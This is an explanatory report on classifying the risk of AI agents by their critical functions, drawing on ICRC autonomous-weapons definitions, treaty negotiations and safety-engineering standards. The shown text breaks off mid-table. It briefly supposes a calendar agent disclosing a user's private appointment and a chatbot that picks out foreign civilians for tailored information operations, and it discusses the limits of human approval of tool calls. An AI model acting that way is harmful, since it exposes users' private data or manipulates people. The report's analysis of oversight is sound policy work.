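# Classifying the risk of AI agents by their critical functions

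## Critical functions, autonomy and AI agents

Critical-function analysis is a method for deciding which automated systems need special rules. A regulator lists the functions, or tasks, that a system performs, such as navigating, choosing a target or sending an email. The regulator then identifies the critical functions, the few that raise serious concern when no human takes part in them, and attaches rules to those. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, uses the method for weapons. It is much less settled whether the method also works for AI agents, in which a language model acts on the world through other software.

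### Why autonomy belongs to functions

The method starts from a difficulty with the word "autonomous", which may fit some of a machine's functions but not others. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes a remotely piloted aircraft with precision weapons, whose crew normally commands the entire mission from the continental United States. Yet its autopilot can take off and land on its own, though it still needs a human crew to ensure safety of flight, as a spokesperson explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. In July 2021 a test squadron flew a Reaper from Creech Air Force Base to Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, where it landed, taxied and took off again before returning. According to AFRC News' *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*, the crew worked by satellite and used camera imagery to give the automated landing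 system its reference points. Drone operators, however, identify the targets, control the weapons and decide to fire, as the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones explains.

The Reaper is largely autonomous on the runway but not at all autonomous in choosing targets, so any single autonomy label for the whole aircraft would be wrong for one of these functions.

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines autonomy as a machine's ability to execute a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. It found that experts use the word in three senses: how far humans take part in the task, how sophisticated the machine's decisions are, and which functions the machine performs alone. SIPRI chose the third because it considers the idea of autonomy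 as a general attribute of systems "imprecise, if not meaningless". Humans can control one function tightly and another not at all, and the degree of control can change during a mission.

A system's sophistication is a poor guide to how concerning it is. A landmine is very simple, but once someone has laid it, the victim sets it off and no human chooses who that will be. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* therefore treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

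The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not make a weapon autonomous under this definition. A Reaper whose human crew chooses its targets is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if it can land itself, but a drone that chose and struck targets itself would be.

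### What an AI agent is

A language model by itself produces only text. A user who wants it to move a meeting gets a list of steps and has to open the calendar, find the event and send the email themselves. Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that the user becomes the model's "hands".

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a software operation that the agent may use, such as reading a file or sending a payment, and a tool call is one use of it. Definitions vary slightly in breadth. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes any compound software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is closer to the definition used here, describing agents as typically just models that use tools in a loop and respond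 to the results.

A good small example to keep in mind is the calendar agent that Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe. Its purpose is to resolve scheduling conflicts automatically each time the user edits the calendar. It has three tools:

- `list_events` lists all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of a given event.
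- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

Scheduling conflicts often have no single right solution. Someone can delay, cancel or move a meeting, and may have to negotiate with the other participants first, so an agent might handle these conflicts better than a fixed rule.

### How a tool call works

Suppose the user of this agent adds a meeting at noon on top of an existing one. Following the loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the agent would proceed roughly like this:

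1. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, sends the model a message about the edit, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that contains the name of a tool, here `list_events`, and any arguments.
3. The application reads the request, runs the operation and gets the calendar entries.
4. The application sends those entries back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
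5. The model either requests another call, perhaps `update_event` with a new time for one of the meetings, or finishes. As long as it keeps requesting tools, the application keeps running them and returning the results.

Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a request, and other software acts on it. A program or a person can refuse the request before that happens, and most proposals for controlling agents rely on this.

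Whether a developer can check a tool call before it runs depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run in the developer's application, so the developer can add a check before them. A few, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished before the developer's application receives the model's request.

An agent's tool list is at best a rough inventory of its functions. A model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send one, so the list helps show what the agent can do, but one tool can serve many functions. With `send_email`, the calendar agent can announce a new time, but it can also apologise, negotiate or accept an invitation on the user's behalf, and a regulator might want to treat those differently.

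### The Model Context Protocol and tool pipelines

Developers once had to maintain a separate connector for each data source that a model used. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace those connectors with a common standard for agents to find and call tools (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The MCP website compares the protocol to a USB-C port. MCP has spread widely. When its maintainers released the July 2026 version, they reported that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

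In MCP, a server offers tools, such as those of a calendar service. A client requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and permitted inputs. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server runs it and returns the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), one host application can run many clients, so a single agent can use tools from several unrelated providers.

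Some of the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) are directly relevant to classifying agents by function. A server's list of tools may change over time. Tools may carry optional annotations that describe their behaviour, but a client must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the application.

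A tool pipeline is the chain of models, tools and data that an agent's work passes through. The calendar agent's pipeline is short, running from the calendar through the model to the mail service and the recipients' inboxes. Some pipelines include other agents. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent and so becomes that agent's user.

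### Agents and fixed programs

A conventional program could use the same three calendar tools to follow one rule. If two events overlap, it moves the newer one to the next free hour and sends every participant a standard message. Anyone who reads the code can predict the order of the tool calls and the wording of the emails.

A fixed program and an AI agent can have identical tools, but a programmer specifies in advance what the program calls, when, and with what content, while the agent decides these things itself. An agent handling a calendar conflict, for example, may email a colleague before it moves anything, move the older meeting, or write three paragraphs of explanation. Anthropic makes the same distinction between "workflows", in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer has written, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. In critical-function analysis,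 making these decisions is an extra function, which the agent performs autonomously by default. This complicates any attempt to judge an agent's risk from its list of tools.

The number of tools an agent has and the degree of supervision can also vary independently. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with dozens of tools may consult its user at every turn. Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" for how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and "agency" for its capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on its tools. Autonomy in their sense belongs to the agent as a whole, and a grade on a scale of such autonomy is an autonomy level. In SIPRI's functional sense, by contrast, the calendar agent would be autonomous in reading the calendar but not in sending email if it had to wait for a person's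 approval before each message.

### Classifying risk and assessing it

Risk classification sorts systems into classes to determine which requirements apply to them, such as a test, a licence, human sign-off or perhaps a ban. Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be for a particular system in a particular setting. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the disagreement about agents.

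A weapon can be classed as autonomous and still do well in a risk assessment. At the meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC explained that its definition did not amount to a prohibition and included existing weapons that do not necessarily raise legal issues. One system discussed there was C-RAM, which defends military bases against incoming rockets and mortar shells and has some autonomy in selecting and attacking them. A speaker said that no one had reported an incident of collateral damage from it in 11 years. C-RAM can do well in an assessment because it fires at rockets, for limited periods, with constantly updated data on civilian flight paths.

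The same holds for tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards institute's report on a workshop of about 140 experts, notes that a risk-based taxonomy will depend on the conditions of deployment. A `send_email` tool acts on the outside world wherever it is installed, but the harm it is likely to do depends on whether it is used by a five-person office or by a hospital writing to patients' families.

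Classification is coarse, but a regulator can do much of it before anyone deploys the system, and similar systems get similar answers. An assessment can be far more accurate, but someone has to know the setting and repeat the work when the setting changes. Critical functions are a proposed way to classify agents. They do not have to predict every harm, but if agents in the "critical" class turn out no more dangerous than the rest, the duties will fall on the wrong systems.

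### The question and the five views

The question, then, is whether critical functions can classify the risk of AI agents and of the pipelines they run in. Five traditions suggest different answers:

- The arms-control view is that regulators should name the few functions a machine must not perform without human control, as the ICRC does with selecting and attacking targets, and regulate those.
- The safety-engineering view ranks each function by how bad the worst credible outcome of its failure would be, and by how far software can bring that outcome about before a person or another safeguard can stop it.
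- The function-by-function view of agents sorts their tools and actions by properties such as whether they only read or also write, and whether anyone can reverse the effect.
- The whole-system view classifies the agent as a unit, by its autonomy level or by its intended use.
- The systems-theoretic view looks for hazards in the interactions among tools, data and people, using methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Doshi and colleagues apply to the calendar agent.

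These five views overlap in places. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, for example, borrows from safety engineering when it argues that less autonomy is tolerable in tasks that risk death, injury or damage to property. But the views differ on three points.

It is unclear whether anyone can list an AI agent's critical functions in advance. The ICRC lists two critical functions, which are the same for every weapon. But an agent's tools may change after deployment, and a tool that runs code can do things that nobody thought to list.

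They also disagree about whether risk lies in single functions at all. The calendar agent can disclose a private appointment to a colleague even though each of its tools works as intended, and defenders of the systems-theoretic view consider such cases typical.

The remaining dispute is over human control. Classifying an agent's functions is meant to show where a person should decide, but making a decision does not always give that person control. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, and a user who starts an agent in the morning may know just as little about the emails it will send by evening. Requiring approval for every call also has a drawback. Doshi and colleagues point out that people who get too many prompts grow used to them. According to the ICRC, an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism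 for doing so to supervise a machine effectively. A confirmation button by itself provides only the mechanism.

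## The arms-control view: regulate selecting and attacking targets

The ICRC introduced the idea of critical functions in 2014, when governments were beginning to discuss autonomous weapons and had to settle which weapons they meant. Modern weapons automate many functions, including navigation, flight control, communications and checks on their own condition. The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that most of these functions raise no special legal or ethical concern, and that the ICRC wanted a way to identify the ones that do. Switzerland summarized the idea in 2018: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

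### Why selecting and attacking targets

The ICRC's argument is mostly about what the user of a weapon knows. A soldier who fires at a truck has chosen that truck, at that time and place, and can judge whether the attack is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon activates a machine that stores a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when its sensors detect a match. The user does not choose the particular target, and probably will not know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

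This matters because the laws of war require judgments about particular targets. An attacker may strike only combatants and military objectives, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions to keep that harm low. The right judgment can change within minutes. If an army borrows a civilian van to drive soldiers to the front, the van is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. A target profile can describe the van but not how it is being used.

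Automated navigation does not create this gap. A faulty autopilot can kill people, but the user still knows what the weapon was supposed to hit. The ICRC's list therefore covers functions that, when automated, keep the user from knowing facts about a target that the user has a legal duty to judge, rather than everything that can go wrong with a weapon.

The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, users must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful. They can do this only if few strikes are possible, and most of the limits the ICRC proposes keep that number low.

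### What the test lets in and leaves out

The test does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers old weapons such as mines and close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The US Navy's Phalanx, one such gun system, entered service in 1980. According to Sari, it searches for, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks the result without operator input during the engagement.

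Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, also qualify. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area its operator has chosen and searches for radar emissions. It compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without human confirmation.

The test excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which advise a human and apply no force themselves.

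The same homing missile can either lock on to an expected target or select targets itself, depending on its settings. A pilot may fire it expecting it to find one particular radar. Sari points out that if the pilot widens the search settings so that the missile can attack any radar of that type in the area, it begins to select targets. A regulator therefore cannot classify the missile without knowing how its user has set it up.

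### The limits that the ICRC attaches

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. The most likely examples are weapons that use machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after activation, and some swarms.

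The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. A person's legal status can change within seconds, because the law protects anyone who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it to fire. The ICRC also considers such weapons ethically unacceptable.

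The remaining weapons would face these restrictions:

| What the treaty would limit | The ICRC's proposal | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike |
| Duration and area | A limited operating time and a limited area | Less can change after the user's assessment |
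| Scale | A limited number of engagements | The user has fewer possible strikes to assess |
| Situation | Only places without civilians or civilian objects | A mistaken or badly timed strike is less likely to harm civilians |
| Supervision | A person who can supervise, intervene in time and deactivate the weapon, as far as feasible | Someone can stop an attack when circumstances change |

Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

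Restricting targets matters because the risk to civilians depends on the target profile. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the sonar signature, shape and movement of one type of enemy submarine. But a weapon designed to detect utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Both weapons select and attack targets autonomously, so a classification based only on these critical functions would put them in the same category.

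The critical functions determine which weapons the rules cover, and the limits address most of the differences in risk among those weapons. Anyone applying this method to AI agents would need both parts. Besides classifying `send_email` as critical, a regulator might limit whom the calendar agent may write to, how many messages it may send and how long it may run before its user checks on it.

Much of the proposal is close to what armies already do. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. This makes the limits look workable, but it also means they have had little testing on the weapons that worry the ICRC most, such as AI-guided swarms and munitions that search for a wider range of targets.

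The ICRC's main precedent is the regulation of mines. In 1907, states agreed that automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lose control of them. Rules adopted in 1980 and 1996 introduced fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live. Most states still considered these rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban those mines in 1997. There is still no general ban on anti-vehicle mines, so this history need not count against the restrictions in the table, some of which closely resemble the earlier ones. The ICRC makes a similar distinction between weapons that target people and those that target objects.

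### The American and British definitions

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same test. Its Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version, quoted by Sari) calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Using this definition does not commit the United States to any of the ICRC's limits.

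Britain adopted a much stricter definition in 2017. Its Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood object in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this definition seems to serve a political aim, since it lets a government reject autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it has. The ministry replaced the definition with a somewhat looser one in 2022.

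The British test is based on how sophisticated a machine is, while the ICRC's is based on what the machine does without a person. The British test leaves out simple weapons that have killed many civilians, and it would include AI agents that can do very little. A language model that works from a plain-English request arguably comes closer to understanding "higher-level intent" than any mine or naval gun, even if its only tool is `list_events`.

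### How the wording changed

Governments have negotiated on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) decides by consensus. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised during the talks. The table shows how the talks treated the critical functions. It draws on Sari's history and, for the last row, Lundgren and Wood's quotation from the group's final report.

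| Date | Source of the wording | Critical functions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | ICRC | "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets" |
| April 2015 | ICRC | Select and attack, with "select" covering search, detection, identification and tracking |
| 2019 | Expert group | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" |
| August 2024 | Rolling text | Identify, select and engage, or support those tasks |
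| November 2024 | Rolling text | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| May 2025 | Rolling text | "select and engage" |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | Identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | Rolling text | The same three, with an exception where the attackers determine the specific target |
| September 2026 | Expert group | The same three, "in a way that results in loss of life" |

Each of these seemingly small edits would change which weapons the rules cover. For instance, the phrase about supporting the tasks could have extended the rules to software that only recommends targets to a human. The chair removed the phrase within three months.

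The word "identify" was the most contentious. The chair dropped it in May 2025, reasoning that a weapon normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already covered both. Many delegations agreed and thought the shorter formula left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from weapons outside the talks. The ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, proposed restoring the word with a definition. The chair restored the word in December but left out the definition.

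The chair also had to close a loophole created by the word "identify". Because people write the target profile, a government could argue that people identify the targets and that its weapon is therefore not autonomous. Under a clause in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. *CCW Report vol 14 no 1*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists this clause among the chair's changes.

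Some delegations then worried that the text would cover ordinary homing missiles. In March 2026 the chair added a sentence excluding weapons whose users choose the specific target, and by June the exclusion also applied when users choose a specific group of targets.

### Five meanings of "identify"

Part of the difficulty was that delegations meant different things by the word. Sari finds at least five senses in the record:

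1. A sensor detects that an object is there at all.
2. A weapon confirms that an object is the particular target that a person chose earlier.
3. A weapon matches an object against a stored target profile and so places it in a category, such as a type of tank. This is now the dominant sense in the talks.
4. People decide, before activation, which category to attack and which features define it.
5. Someone determines that a target is a military objective that the law allows them to attack.

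With a Harpy, people decide before launch which radar signatures are hostile. The weapon then detects an emission and matches it to one of those signatures. No person looks at that particular radar and judges its legal status before the strike. A government that says "humans identify the targets" might be right only about the work done before launch.

Selection is no simpler, because it is a long series of choices that narrows a pool of candidates. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, staff nominate and develop candidates, reviewers check that each one is lawful, and a commander ranks and approves them. Forces in the field confirm the target before they fire. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon, because people always take some of the steps.

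### "And" or "or"

Delegations also disagreed about whether the definition should join the functions with "and" or "or". A weapon must perform all of them autonomously to count under "and", while one may be enough under "or".

Supporters of "and" do not want to regulate weapons that armies already use lawfully. Supporters of "or" fear that if a machine finds, tracks and proposes targets, and a tired operator presses "approve" each time, a government could say that a human does the selecting and that the rules do not apply. At the first session of 2025, the "and" camp cited the group's 2019 conclusion as authority, although that conclusion uses "or". The "and" camp has prevailed in the drafts since December 2025.

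Sari takes the worry about rubber-stamping seriously but does not think "or" solves it. If the machine identifies and attacks while people make every selection, those people have chosen the targets in advance, and the weapon is not autonomous under the June text. If people do all the identifying and the machine selects, the machine seems to have nothing left to choose, except to formally approve a target that people have already found and checked.

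He would go back to "select and engage", with "select" understood broadly enough to include identification. The important question is then how the operator and the system divide the work. He describes three arrangements:

- The system does everything, from finding new targets to approving them. Sari considers this unrealistic for now. A UN panel described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 as able to "fire, forget and find", but he replies that this does not show that they carried out every stage of selection themselves.
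- A person chooses one specific target and the system only delivers the force, so the system selects nothing.
- A person chooses a category of target and the system finds and attacks members of it. The Harpy works this way, and Sari thinks the interesting legal problems are here.

This seems to describe real weapons better than any list of verbs does, and it explains why the pilot's search settings matter. But it gives a regulator less help in drawing a line. Most of the difficult weapons fall into the third group, and a regulator who knows how people and machines share the work still doesn't know how much sharing is too much. It is also unclear whether the proposal deals with rubber-stamping. As long as the definition requires a weapon to act "without human intervention", a government can still cite the operator who presses the button as human intervention.

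The same question suits AI agents fairly well. When the calendar agent emails a colleague, its developer has chosen the tools, its user has set the goal, and the model has selected the recipient, timing and wording. Calling the email "autonomous" or "human-controlled" would leave out most of what a regulator needs to know.

### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the definition, the agreed elements cover existing law, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and responsibility.

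Austria told the same session that the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs and made other fundamental changes at the last minute. Still, Austria and many other states wanted the agreed elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for such a treaty, had counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the group's text.

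The Review Conference had to make the decision in Geneva in November. Negotiations did not start, because Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to the commentator Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the text should be binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). More than 100 states had wanted new law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), but all 128 parties to the convention had to agree.

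States agreed on a list of critical functions but could not agree to negotiate binding rules for them. This is some evidence that governments with very different interests can accept a short list, though they may have accepted this one more easily because it did not yet commit them to anything.

Russia objects to common limits. In the September session that the United Nations transcribed, its delegate argued that existing law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. The objection has some merit. One time limit for all weapons would make little sense, because an hour of operation over empty sea is very different from an hour over a city.

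The ICRC names the things that need a limit, such as duration and area, but leaves the values open. States have written common technical requirements into weapons treaties before. To be exempt from the ban in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a weapon must, among other things, carry no more than nine explosive submunitions, each built to find and attack a single object. Austria worries that if the matter is left to individual governments, many different national interpretations could weaken the law they are all supposed to follow.

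### What makes a function critical

A more theoretical objection is that no function is critical in itself. Selecting a target is critical only because a legal rule applies to it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are lawful. Sari argues that this duty concerns the specific person or object under attack, not just a category.

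If this is right, the ICRC's two functions might not be the only critical ones. Estimating civilian harm and choosing a munition are also decisions with legal consequences. Sari separates them from target selection because they concern the means and effects of an attack. But under the ICRC's definition, a weapon would not be autonomous if its operator picked every target, even if its software estimated the civilian harm and chose the warhead.

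The ICRC can answer that the general law still governs such a weapon, and that its own special rules are for cases where the user does not know the target. That is a fair defence of a short list, but the objection shows how much the list relies on a developed body of law that every party to the talks already accepts. No equally unified law governs what software may do on someone's behalf, so a regulator who called `send_email` a critical function would first have to say which rule or interest made it critical.

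### The dispute over mines

Whether mines count as autonomous weapons depends on what one thinks is wrong with such weapons. The ICRC includes them, but Sari does not. In his view, selecting means choosing among alternatives, and a mine typically reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing anything. Many delegations also treat mines as outside the talks because the CCW already has a protocol on them.

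The practical reason is good enough for treaty drafting, since one weapon doesn't need two sets of rules. Sari's conceptual argument is weaker. The ICRC includes weight among the properties a sensor may measure, and a mine that only a heavy vehicle can set off has a target profile, though a very crude one. It is hard to say how much more discriminating a weapon must be before its reaction counts as a choice.

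More importantly, the ICRC is concerned that the user of a weapon does not know who or what it will strike. This is true of someone who lays a mine, whether or not the mine can be said to "select" its target. If the ICRC were concerned about handing choices to machines, it would have less reason to worry about mines than about a Harpy.

Applied to software, the ICRC's reading would cover some fixed programs as well as agents. The rule-following calendar program makes no meaningful choices, but its user may not know who it will message next month.

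### Is the class too broad?

Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition, which they attribute to the United States, the ICRC and many others, covers too much to be useful in most debates. It puts landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles in one class, although they raise very different problems. Read literally, it could include combat dogs and exclude a broken autonomous weapon. They think the expert group's 2026 definition is also too broad. Its reference to loss of life hardly narrows it, because a system built only to destroy missiles can kill people when debris falls on a town.

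Their remedy is a basic definition that people extend with modules to suit their purpose. The basic definition covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The modules specify details such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon targets people or objects, and whether it operates in a swarm.

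"Machine-based" and "if properly functioning" are sensible fixes, and the ICRC could adopt them without losing anything. The two sides disagree less about breadth than they appear to. Lundgren and Wood accept that a broad definition works for establishing fundamental norms, which is much of what a treaty does. Several of their modules also resemble the ICRC's limits. They would separate anti-personnel from anti-materiel weapons in the definition, while the ICRC does so in the rules. The ICRC's approach makes it harder for a government to define its weapons out of the treaty, but it also means that calling a particular weapon "autonomous" gives people little information about how dangerous it is.

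One of their hypothetical examples is an AI agent, a chatbot that runs information operations, picking out foreign civilians online and sending them tailored messages without human input. It might count as an autonomous weapon because it selects targets and, in a loose sense, engages them.

The chatbot would not meet the ICRC's definition, because the ICRC takes "engage" to mean applying force. Sari finds that nobody in the UN talks has proposed a different meaning. Apart from force, the chatbot fits the definition closely. It finds people who match a description and acts on them, and its user does not know whom it will reach or when.

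The arms-control list can be so short because every function on it leads to the use of force, which is nearly always serious. The effects of an AI agent's tool calls vary much more. A call may move a meeting by an hour or empty a bank account, so a regulator would need some way to rank calls by the harm they could do.

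## The safety-engineering view: rank each function by the harm its failure can do

Engineers who build aircraft, cars and factory machines have for decades used functional hazard analysis to rank functions by potential harm. An engineer lists a system's functions, works out how each could fail, and rates the worst credible outcome. The rating determines how thoroughly the developer must design and test that function. A function is critical if its failure could kill someone or cause some other serious loss, even if no legal rule singles it out.

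### How functional hazard analysis works

Safety rules explicitly treat industrial robots as dangerous. The ICRC, which reviewed civilian safety standards for lessons about weapons, describes an American standard under which barriers or cages keep people away from robot arms. The arm must stop if someone enters the enclosed area while it is running by itself, and a loss of power must not make it drop a dangerous load.

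The US military's safety standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. Someone who followed it would analyse the arm roughly like this:

1. Break the arm down into its main components and list what each one does. Suppose this gives three functions: moving a load, holding a load, and stopping when someone enters the cage.
2. For each function, consider what happens if it stops working, works badly, or works at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The stop function might never trigger, or might trigger a second late.
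3. Follow each failure through to its final outcome. If the arm stops late, it may crush a worker.
4. Rate the severity of that outcome.
5. Decide whether hardware, software or a person will perform the function, and set requirements to match.
6. Update the analysis whenever the design changes, or the way people use the arm.

The arm may run for years without needing its stop function, but that function is still as critical as any other, because a worker could die if it fails even once.

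The standard has four grades of severity. An outcome belongs in a grade if it meets any one of that grade's criteria, which include environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
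| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

A function is safety-critical if its failure or incorrect operation would directly cause an accident in one of the two most severe grades. The current edition is the Department of Defense's amended *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

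### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

An engineer can usually assess the risk of a mechanical part by combining the severity of a failure with its probability, because there are records of how often similar parts have failed. The Department of Defense does not consider this enough for software. Most programs are specific to one application, so there is little relevant history for estimating how often a function will fail.

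For software, the standard therefore combines severity with control authority, meaning how far the software can bring about an accident before a person or another safeguard stops it. This gives the following matrix, in which a lower number means stricter requirements:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably intervene before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
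| **Semi-autonomous:** independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or the software displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another controller must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
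| **No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, the developer must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At level 2 the developer can skip analysing the code, and at level 3 the design as well. Level 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and level 5 requires none of this work.

Suppose software controls the robot arm as it moves crates in a military depot. The arm could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. A separate switch on the cage door cuts the power before the arm can reach anyone who walks in, so the software counts as semi-autonomous. Together, these ratings give an index of 1, so the developer has to do all the work above, including the code analysis. If the developer leaves any of it undone, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Its manager then has to decide whether to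 pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

Removing the switch would make the arm much more dangerous but would not change the index, because the top two cells in the Catastrophic column are both 1. The index determines how much scrutiny the software gets, and the Department notes that the matrix is not an assessment of risk.

Human approval also has a limited effect on the index. A confirmation button alone would not put a system in the third category, which requires several independent safeguards for each hazard as well as a person to complete the command. Even with all of these, software that could kill someone gets an index of 2.

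### Cars, factories and aircraft

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses three ratings. Severity is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm, and a higher number means it is harder to avoid. Together these give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. For severity ratings from 1 to 3, exposure ratings from 1 to 4 and controllability ratings from 1 to 3, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

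The same failure can get very different ratings in different situations. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 3,000 cases from industrial projects in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Their ratings range from QM to C, depending on factors such as speed, weather and who is nearby. A carmaker has to design for the highest rating that applies.

Such ratings take judgement. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each of these cases and agreed on about 90 percent of the ratings. Wu and colleagues also tested nine language models, which often described the hazards plausibly but rated them poorly, especially for controllability. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for ASIL, on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Stronger models have come out since, but a developer who wanted a model to rate an agent's functions would still need experts' ratings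 to check it against.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets instead. It applies to safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a specific hazardous event threatens. The switch on the cage door performs such a function. Engineers work out how much risk the function has to remove and assign it one of four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs):

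| Level | If the function has to act at most once a year, it must fail less than | If it has to act more often or continuously, it must fail dangerously less than |
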